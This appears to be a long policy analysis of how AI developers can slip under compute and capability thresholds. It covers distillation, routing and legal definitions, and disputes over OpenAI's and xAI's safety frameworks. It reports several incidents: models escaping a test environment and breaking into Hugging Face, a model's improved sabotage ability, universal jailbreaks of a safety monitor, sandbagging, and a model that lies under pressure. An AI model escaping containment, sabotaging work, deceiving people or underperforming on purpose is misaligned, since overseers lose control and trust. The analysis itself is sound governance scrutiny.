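The example exceeds the cumulative threshold by 2.6%, which is less than the uncertainty in many compute estimates. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the percentage of that speed they achieved. Assuming 48% instead of 50% for that percentage would lower the total by 4%, to about 9.85 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. A company that relies on a compute threshold should therefore choose its counting method before training the model and treat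 a result close to the threshold as exceeding it.

### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, speed up a new agent's reinforcement learning by using agents the developer has already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about ten times, but the evidence is mixed. Orca, a small model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In one study, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, but 2 to 5 times less to beat it. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but size is not the same as training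 compute. In other experiments, the best students needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold reduction. Tenfold is therefore near the top of the range, and much of the evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards.

A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. They point out that this works only if regulators do not check for unreleased models.

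Suppose the developer in the example uses its fine-tuned model as a teacher and achieves the full tenfold saving, so that training the student takes 1.026 × 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. One is to cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, but this fails if the 15% rule keeps the teacher's counted compute below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵. A rule about teachers works properly only if the teacher's compute is counted cumulatively. The other remedy is to make the threshold ten times lower for reused models, which the student would narrowly exceed.

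### Model expansion

A developer can also build a large model around a smaller one it has already trained. It copies the trained parameters into the larger model, adds new ones, and continues training. The larger model learns faster because it starts with some trained parameters.

In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this reduced training compute by roughly 20% to 76%. The largest saving, 76.4%, was on DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, and a different method saved 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. These models are tiny compared with one trained on nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, so the range is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could save today.

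A cumulative count stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting training into stages that each fall below it. But it doesn't account for techniques that reduce the total compute needed. If expansion halves the compute needed for training, a developer can use 6 × 10²⁵ operations to produce a model that would otherwise have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest reductions in compute. A regulator would then need to know which techniques the developer had used, as well as how much compute.

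### Extra compute at the time of use

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A developer can improve the answers by using more compute on each one, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.

Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Somebody still has to recognise the correct answer. That is often easy in programming, where a computer can run the code, but it is much harder in a field where testing an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

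Pistillo and Villalobos compare the compute used for each request with what is normal for a model whose size and training data are efficiently balanced. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount usually lets a developer train with about 100 times less compute. The benefit then levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. These figures rely on work that Epoch AI, a research group, published in 2023, before models that reason at length became common.

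One proposal is to convert extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. Under the proposal's estimated conversion rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each request would count as if it had been trained with 10²⁶. One objection is that using more inference to avoid a threshold is expensive, because the developer pays for it on every request. This objection is good for a chatbot with millions of users, but much weaker for an internal research system or an attacker who needs only one good answer.

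The proposal is also impractical because customers can run more attempts, or connect a model to software that does so, long after training ends. The model's official total would depend on how other people used it. *Beyond Training* found that existing compute thresholds attach no obligation to inference. It recommends keeping them as a first screen for potentially capable models and treating what happens after training as a separate problem. For a safety framework, the simpler solution is to evaluate each model with as much inference compute as a serious user could afford.

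### How legal texts draw the boundary

In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The fine-tuned model in the example is therefore a frontier model. The student probably isn't one, because it is a new network that learned from the teacher's output and is hard to describe as a modification of the teacher.

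SB 53 would still apply to the company if it kept the teacher secret, because the law covers a developer that has trained a frontier model, whether or not it has released one. A large developer must also assess the risks of using such models internally. But the law requires a public report on a new model only when the company deploys a frontier model, so the company could release the student without publishing a report.

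The definition of a developer leaves another gap. Suppose a parent company trains the base model and its subsidiary fine-tunes it. Together they use more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither does alone. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so on a literal reading neither company qualifies. The law counts affiliates together only to determine whether a developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A court might treat the two stages as one, as the House of Lords did with Ramsay's loans, but a drafter could easily remove the doubt. New York's current text defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and SB 53's definitions contain no equivalent.

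The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used more detailed categories. It would have extended a developer's duties to any "covered model derivative", including unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A copy fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as a covered model itself.

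All these categories began with a model that was already covered. The base model in the example was below 10²⁶, so the extra 14% would probably not have counted, and the student model would not have been covered either. An earlier draft also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording might have covered efficient student models, but developers would have found it harder to predict whether it applied to them.

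SB 1047 would also have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable. This applied if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. The clause would have helped a court collect from a company that hid its assets in an affiliate. It would not have combined two affiliates' training runs to decide whether any duty existed. The councils in *Hurstwood* faced a similar distinction between avoiding an existing debt and preventing one from arising.

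New York's legislature addressed distillation directly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a distilled student of a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the compute to train it cost more than $5 million. The rule was clear, but a developer could have found several ways around it:

- It covered supervised learning, which left room to argue that reinforcement learning from a teacher did not count.
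- The student had to be smaller than the teacher.
- The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute, so a student of a student was not covered.
- The cost included only the final training run.

The last condition also applied to teachers, whose compute had to cost more than $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so the base run in the example would have cost about $90 million. If that was the final training run, neither the teacher nor the student would have been covered.

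The distillation rule never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text and adopted California's cumulative definition, effective January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this may make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. The amendment also removed the only provision in either state's enacted law that expressly dealt with student models.

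The European Commission takes a broader view of what counts as one model. It treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts, including work others do on the developer's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore cannot restart the count toward a threshold by giving an update a new name or paying a contractor to fine-tune the model.

A different test applies when an independent company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An independent company could therefore add 14% to the base model's training compute without reaching that limit, whereas all of that compute would count toward the model's total if the original developer did the same work. The difference is reasonable as long as the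 companies really are independent.

The EU's treatment of distillation is less clear. Under its guidelines, the European Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including discarded examples, but not the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. A developer could reduce a student's total by publishing the teacher's answers, although its competitors could then use them too. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Yet it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, and gives this difficulty as its reason for reading "model" broadly. A regulator could argue that a company's student belongs to its teacher's lifecycle, even though the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice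 can settle the question.

| Text | Fine-tuned model, 1.026 × 10²⁶ | Distilled student, 1.026 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals | Not covered, because 14% is below the 15% limit | Covered if the threshold falls tenfold for students |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably not covered, because the base model was below the threshold | Probably not covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Covered | Probably not covered |
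| RAISE Act as first signed | Probably not covered, because the final run cost too little | Not covered unless the teacher was |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Covered, because the base model alone exceeded 10²⁵ | Covered, because it exceeds 10²⁵ itself |

The EU's rules cover the student because their threshold is ten times lower, so a slightly smaller student would avoid the presumption. But the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes. The Commission has a similar power under the Digital Markets Act to designate a platform company that splits its services to get under the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes. A voluntary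 framework could require a company to test every model above a compute threshold, and use capability to decide which other models it must test.

### Several models that work as one

Capability thresholds avoid many of these problems. If a student model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it crosses the threshold no matter how little compute its training used. But the company still has to decide what to test, and a product may contain more than one model.

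Suppose a company promises new safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Each attack has three stages: find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and move through the victim's network. The company has three specialised models, each of which succeeds at its own stage 90% of the time and always fails at the other two, so none can complete an attack alone. If software passes the work from one model to the next, and their failures are independent, together they complete 0.9³ of the attacks, or about 73%.

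A router, which is software that sends each request to the most suitable model, can have the same effect. If a test contains equal numbers of separate tasks in the same three skills, each specialised model scores 30%, but the combined product scores 90%.

Compute rules do not handle such systems well. SB 53 covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use, so a specialised model may fall outside the law however much compute its training used. The European Commission similarly excludes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations if it can only transcribe speech or play chess. The Commission adds up the compute when a developer merges the weights of several models, but a router leaves their weights separate.

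The dangerous ability may also be in a tool rather than in any of the models. For example, a model that is poor at protein design may be able to operate a specialised program that does it well. If the company tests the model without that program and then sells the two together, the test results will understate what customers can do.

SB 1047 dealt with this by defining "post-training modification" to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Developers would have had to explain how their tests covered the risks of such changes. The original RAISE Act required a similar explanation of whether a model could become more dangerous when combined with other software or "executed with increased computational resources", which would have covered extra inference. New York's replacement text contains neither requirement.

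A company cannot test its models with every tool that somebody else might build, but it can test the strongest combination of models and tools that it sells or uses itself. SB 1047 excluded harm from combined software if the covered model had not materially contributed to that harm, which would have protected a developer whose model played only a trivial part.

There appears to be no public case of a developer deliberately splitting a model to stay below a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos give only hypothetical examples. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has done it, since many developers do not publish their compute totals. Distillation and routing also save money, so a company could usually give a commercial reason for using them. An aggregation clause would make that reason irrelevant. Chips are easier to check than models because buyers need to know their specifications.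 Manufacturers have designed some chips to fall just under export thresholds.

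## Cases in which an evaluation or a trigger was reinterpreted

Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides up its models, but they can compare its framework with the system card it publishes at launch, and several disputes have started from such comparisons. The best documented concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether three words in the company's Preparedness Framework set a condition or only explained a risk.

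### A High rating for cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model is High in this area if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI used three tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model had to break into a system and find hidden text. In CVE-Bench, it had to exploit real flaws in web applications, and in Cyber Range, it had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex reached OpenAI's threshold on all three, which no earlier model had done. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

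The rating triggered several duties. In the framework, OpenAI gives each threshold a row in a table, with one column for the associated risk and another for the required safeguards. The High rows differ in both columns:

| Area | Does the risk column mention long-range autonomy? | Main requirements in the safeguards column |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | No | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
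| Cybersecurity | Yes | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | No | Security controls |

Safeguards against misalignment protect against a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. According to the risk column, a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" this ability, undermine the company's handling of every other risk. But the safeguards column requires the misalignment safeguards without mentioning autonomy.

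OpenAI did not have safeguards of that standard. It had monitored its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which it shows that its safeguards are sufficient. It wrote in a note in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and would make this clearer in future versions.

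### The two readings

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. It read the safeguards column on its own, so that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company's spokesperson said that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed the result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He said that instead of calling the criteria ambiguous, OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted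 that it had not followed it.

The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Cybersecurity is the only area where a High rating requires misalignment safeguards, and the only one where the risk column mentions long-range autonomy. It is reasonable to think that the safeguards are required because of the autonomy risk.

But other parts of the framework count against OpenAI's reading. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy in a separate table of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track formally. For that category, the table lists requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. If that entry already covers every cyber-capable model with long-range autonomy, the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds little on OpenAI's reading. It adds much more on the Midas Project's reading, which extends it to cyber-capable models whose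 autonomy nobody has established. OpenAI could reply that the research table lists only "potential" responses, so the cybersecurity row turns a possible duty into a firm one.

In the framework, OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning that the model cannot carry out tasks on its own, among the claims a company might make in a misalignment safeguards case. OpenAI could therefore have made this claim in a Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI leaders who review such reports, would then have had to judge the evidence for the claim and any remaining risk. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, however, the same claim means that no report is needed.

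The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, though OpenAI's is a plausible account of what the drafters wanted. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the dispute, that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI appealed to the purpose of the rule and its critics relied on the wording, the reverse of the roles they would have in a tax case. A clause telling readers to follow the purpose of each promise might have helped OpenAI, since the risk column is the nearest thing to a statement of purpose. To prevent this, a framework could let readers use a promise's purpose to extend a duty but never to reduce one.

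### How OpenAI judged autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and no pass mark. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line.

The evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that the security company Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks independently.

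Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than earlier models. It warned that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did. But Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit the sabotage, so its tests could not show whether the model would manage a long campaign unaided.

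OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. For cybersecurity, it lacked definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it had no evidence that it considered sufficient, so it treated the ability as absent. A company that cannot measure an ability has no more basis for ruling it out than for confirming it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its existing deployment tests had missed unwanted behaviour by another internal model, which was built to work for very long periods, and warned that tests meant for shorter tasks could miss such behaviour.

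### The drafting faults

If autonomy was meant to be a condition, it belonged in the safeguards column, where readers would look for OpenAI's duties and where the words "for large-scale internal deployment" already limit the same duty. Because it was in the description of the risk instead, the company could treat it as a condition for one model and as background for another. The framework also gave no default for an ability without a reliable test. A clause that counted such a condition as met until the company could rule it out would have settled the case, even on OpenAI's reading.

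OpenAI also published its clarification too late. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had predicted that its models would soon cross the High cybersecurity threshold, so it had at least two months to check what would follow when one did. It published the clarification with the release, so nobody outside the company could object before the reading took effect. It also put the clarification in a system card and left the framework unchanged, so anyone who read only the framework would still have found the unconditional duty.

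OpenAI could have openly amended the framework first, or followed the more cautious reading until it did. Anthropic had also acted on a disputed reading when it replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests, but it thought the new tasks made a stronger test, whereas OpenAI's reading removed a safeguard.

### What happened next

In February 2026, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public ruling on which reading was right. OpenAI soon faced the same question again because it also applied High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

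The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked for days without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that this met OpenAI's own condition and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident thoroughly and would publish a technical report. The incident involved a newer public model and a stronger unreleased one, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, but it does show that the missing test mattered within months.

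OpenAI was still preparing the next version of the framework in August, six months after promising clearer wording, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as controls on internal deployment.

A related dispute began in September over the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness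 Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not include an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. On that reading, the missing tiers may look like a presentation detail, but if the document contains promises of its own, OpenAI left them unfulfilled three times. A company with two frameworks should therefore state which one prevails and specify that an assessment under one does not replace an assessment promised under the other.

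### Choosing the benchmark

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tied one of its promises to a single benchmark. In its framework of August 2025, it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict under pressure what it otherwise treats as true. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

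If the promise had no exception for coding models, xAI broke it and defended the breach with an unwritten condition, much like the one in OpenAI's dispute. Gallagher argues that the exception also makes little sense, since a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act through software than when it can only chat. A framework can rule out unwritten conditions by listing its exceptions and stating that there are no others.

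xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the threshold, so it is more likely the rate of lying. In that case xAI kept its promise by a single percentage point. A model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time, and a company with one number to meet can train its model until it gets there. The score would then stop being good evidence about the model's honesty elsewhere, let alone about the risk of losing control of it. MASK could still be useful as one of several tests, if failing any of them triggered the safeguards.

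Several tests do not solve the problem if the company can alter them. For the GPT-5.3-Codex release, OpenAI added four scenarios to Cyber Range, all of which its two earlier Codex models failed. This changed the overall pass rates:

| Model | 11 older scenarios | All 15 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

If the pass mark had been 85%, GPT-5.3-Codex would have crossed it on the older scenarios but not on the full set. OpenAI had good reasons to add harder tasks, and it still concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Another company could make the same change and truthfully report that its model had scored below the mark. A framework can close this loophole and still allow tests to improve by requiring the company to report results on both the old and new versions for one release and to act on whichever gives the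 higher danger rating.

### Choosing the version to test

A company trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. It may test an early checkpoint and release a later, more capable one. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to estimate the full ability an attacker could draw from the "deployment candidate", which ties capability tests to a version close to release. It expects to reuse many existing safeguards with little new stress-testing.

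OpenAI used that flexibility for GPT-5.3-Codex. It hired testers to attack its Safety Reasoner, a separate model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. They spent 3,526 hours attacking it while it monitored GPT-5.2 Thinking and later GPT-5.2-Codex, not the model OpenAI was about to release. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably got prohibited answers to all six sample requests. OpenAI disclosed the mismatch and thought that a newer model would probably not change the results significantly. That is reasonable for a monitor that works outside the model, though a more capable model might write harmful answers that are harder for the monitor to detect.

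OpenAI also decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking", so it could launch and fix them later. The framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish the number of jailbreaks that would have delayed the launch. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard passed a test or the company decided afterwards that the result was acceptable.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because safety training can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI promises to run its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may mean building a separate variant. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or deliberately limited its answers to about 8% of one set of biology questions, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so for 30%. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This cautious scoring prevents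 refusals from lowering a model's score, but it cannot measure abilities that extra training would add.

For that, the company would have to fine-tune the model on dangerous material and test the result. OpenAI gives this as an example of what it should do if it plans to release the weights. The example does not clearly cover a thief who trains the stolen weights further. A company could close this gap by promising to test whatever version the most capable attacker in its own threat model could produce, including one who steals the weights.

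### Replacing a test with opinion

When test results are unclear, a company can ask its experts. OpenAI relied on internal judgement to support its proxy tests for autonomy, and its framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the available evidence. This is sensible because a benchmark can be wrong in ways that an experienced researcher will notice. But the experts work for the company and may know how a positive finding would hurt it.

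Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. But Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

A staff survey can make such opinions look like a measurement. Suppose a company promises new safeguards once a model can do a junior researcher's job, and asks twenty employees whether it can. Two might say yes if the question is about the model as it works today, and nine if it allows for three months of work on better tools. The company could choose the first question and report that 90% of its experts consider the model below the threshold. To prevent this, the company would have to set the question, the respondents and the result that triggers action before anyone sees the model. It should also treat a substantial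 minority of yes answers as a failure to rule the ability out.

### Treating uncertainty as a reason to act

OpenAI resolved doubt against its own interests when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity. It considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of them included a well-defended target. OpenAI could have used this gap to argue that the model was still below the threshold, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that rating. It later imposed monitoring on Astra before confirming that model's Critical rating.

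As a precaution, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to hold back on risky requests, monitored conversations, and required customers who often used its riskier hacking functions to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were risky. Some customers with harmless requests would therefore have lost access to the model's full abilities.

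OpenAI chose to be cautious, but its framework did not clearly require it to. When a model passes the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. The group could choose differently for the next model. The framework has a firmer rule for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In that case, OpenAI must either find a way to overcome the behaviour or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's ability. A similar rule for every threshold would commit OpenAI to repeating its good decision on cybersecurity, and would have applied to autonomy as well.

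### Evidence about intent

OpenAI was cautious about cybersecurity, where it had spent months preparing safeguards, and less cautious about autonomy, where its safeguards were not ready. The public documents fit two explanations. A critic could conclude that OpenAI let the launch date determine which doubts it acted on. Alternatively, because OpenAI had tests and thresholds for cybersecurity but not for autonomy, its staff might have made the same decisions without considering the launch.

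OpenAI's openness is also hard to interpret. It published the note about ambiguity and the admission about its monitoring, which a company trying to hide a breach would probably have left out. But SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so omitting them carried a legal risk. Asking whether OpenAI would have acted the same way without the commitment doesn't help, because there would have been no commitment to clarify.

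Case reports are also a poor guide to which companies behave worst. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI published a detailed framework and a system card that outsiders could compare with it. A company with a vague framework and a two-page system card would have given the Midas Project much less evidence. The Midas Project also looks for failures, so its cases show how wording can fail but not how often it does.

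Internal records could settle more, but they are hard to obtain. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under unfair-competition and nuisance law, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. For the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the most useful records would be dated messages showing when OpenAI's staff first noticed the disputed wording and whether they were already planning misalignment safeguards for the launch.

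## Cases that turned on what counts as a covered model or a deployment

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards the model needed once OpenAI had rated it. A company may not have to rate a model at all if it decides that the model is outside its framework or that the release is not a deployment.

### OpenAI's scope clause

OpenAI sets the scope of its Preparedness Framework in section 3.2. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. This is a cautious test, because a model that will probably fall short can still have a plausible chance. OpenAI gives four examples:

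- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only inside the company
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

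OpenAI names o1 and o3 as frontier models but does not define the term in this section. That should matter little, since a model outside the frontier is still covered if it might reach a threshold. The word "unexpectedly" in the last example is odd, because a team that fine-tunes a model on virology papers to make it better at biology expects the improvement. The general test would still cover that model, but an engineer who treated the examples as a checklist could leave it out.

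A footnote to the last example covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing (storing with less precise numbers, so that it takes less computing power to run) a model it has already found to be below the High threshold. These will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Some exemption is necessary, because developers make many variants and most differ little from the original. But the tests that the footnote allows OpenAI to skip would give the best evidence of an increase.

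A series of small updates is harder to deal with. Suppose a model scores 40% on a biology test and OpenAI treats 60% as a sign of High capability. Four updates then add six points each. None looks significant on its own, but the last version scores 64%. OpenAI does not specify in the footnote whether to compare a new version with the original or with the one before it. On a strict reading, only the first update is exempt, because OpenAI has formally cleared only the original model, while on a looser reading the whole series is exempt.

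The Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination" in ambiguous cases about the framework's scope, although on safeguards it only makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and to let employees request a summary, but it does not promise to announce when the group finds a model to be outside the framework. The public may therefore learn of such a decision only when a model appears without a system card.

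OpenAI may not publish test results for every covered model. In section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish its results for "major deployments". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the new text, it promised findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI could therefore test a model that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, but not publish the results because it considers the release neither a major deployment nor a frontier model release.

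### Scope at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. For an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before. Because the 30 days run from that determination and not from the model's first use, a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The internal rule also covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research, not biological weapons. Anthropic does not specify whether a model available only to selected customers counts as public or internal.

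Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has the most detailed definitions of deployment among the three companies:

| Type of deployment | Who can use the model | What Google DeepMind requires |
|---|---|---|
| External | Anyone outside Google | A capability assessment before a new frontier model's first release, and safeguards if it has reached a threshold |
| Low-risk external | Particular outside groups, in a small private release | The same, but it may skip the assessment if the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold |
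| Internal | Google employees | Security for the weights, but no added safeguards against misuse |
| High-risk internal | Google employees, for work such as automating AI research | Safeguards once the model reaches a threshold for AI research or misalignment |

These categories depend on who can use the model and what they use it for. The exemption for low-risk releases is well designed because whoever approves such a release has to assume the worst about an unassessed model.

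Google DeepMind's definition of a model is more open to dispute. A frontier model's general capabilities must "near or exceed those of other Google models", so the standard rises as Google's best model improves. A cheap model could cross a danger threshold and still be too far behind Google's other models to count as a frontier model. Versions whose abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run also count as one model, and only the first is guaranteed a full assessment. Google DeepMind does another assessment for a later version if it has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

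### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card on April 14, 2025, the day before it published the new framework. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's improved performance made a safety report more important.

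OpenAI gave a fuller defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and put some safety results on a new web page. Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, said the model added no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which had a system card. This is a reasonable argument for fewer tests, since a weaker model is less likely to cross a threshold. But OpenAI released o3 two days after it first released GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not have checked the comparison when GPT-4.1 came out.

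OpenAI had also used the label inconsistently. In February 2025, the first version of its system card for GPT-4.5 described the model as not a frontier model, but OpenAI soon removed that line. In April, it listed GPT-4.5 among the examples of its practice of reporting on "each frontier model release". A developer reading that list could reasonably have expected a card for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI was offering as a replacement for GPT-4.5. It is hard to call the lack of one a breach, because OpenAI decides at each launch which models count as frontier models.

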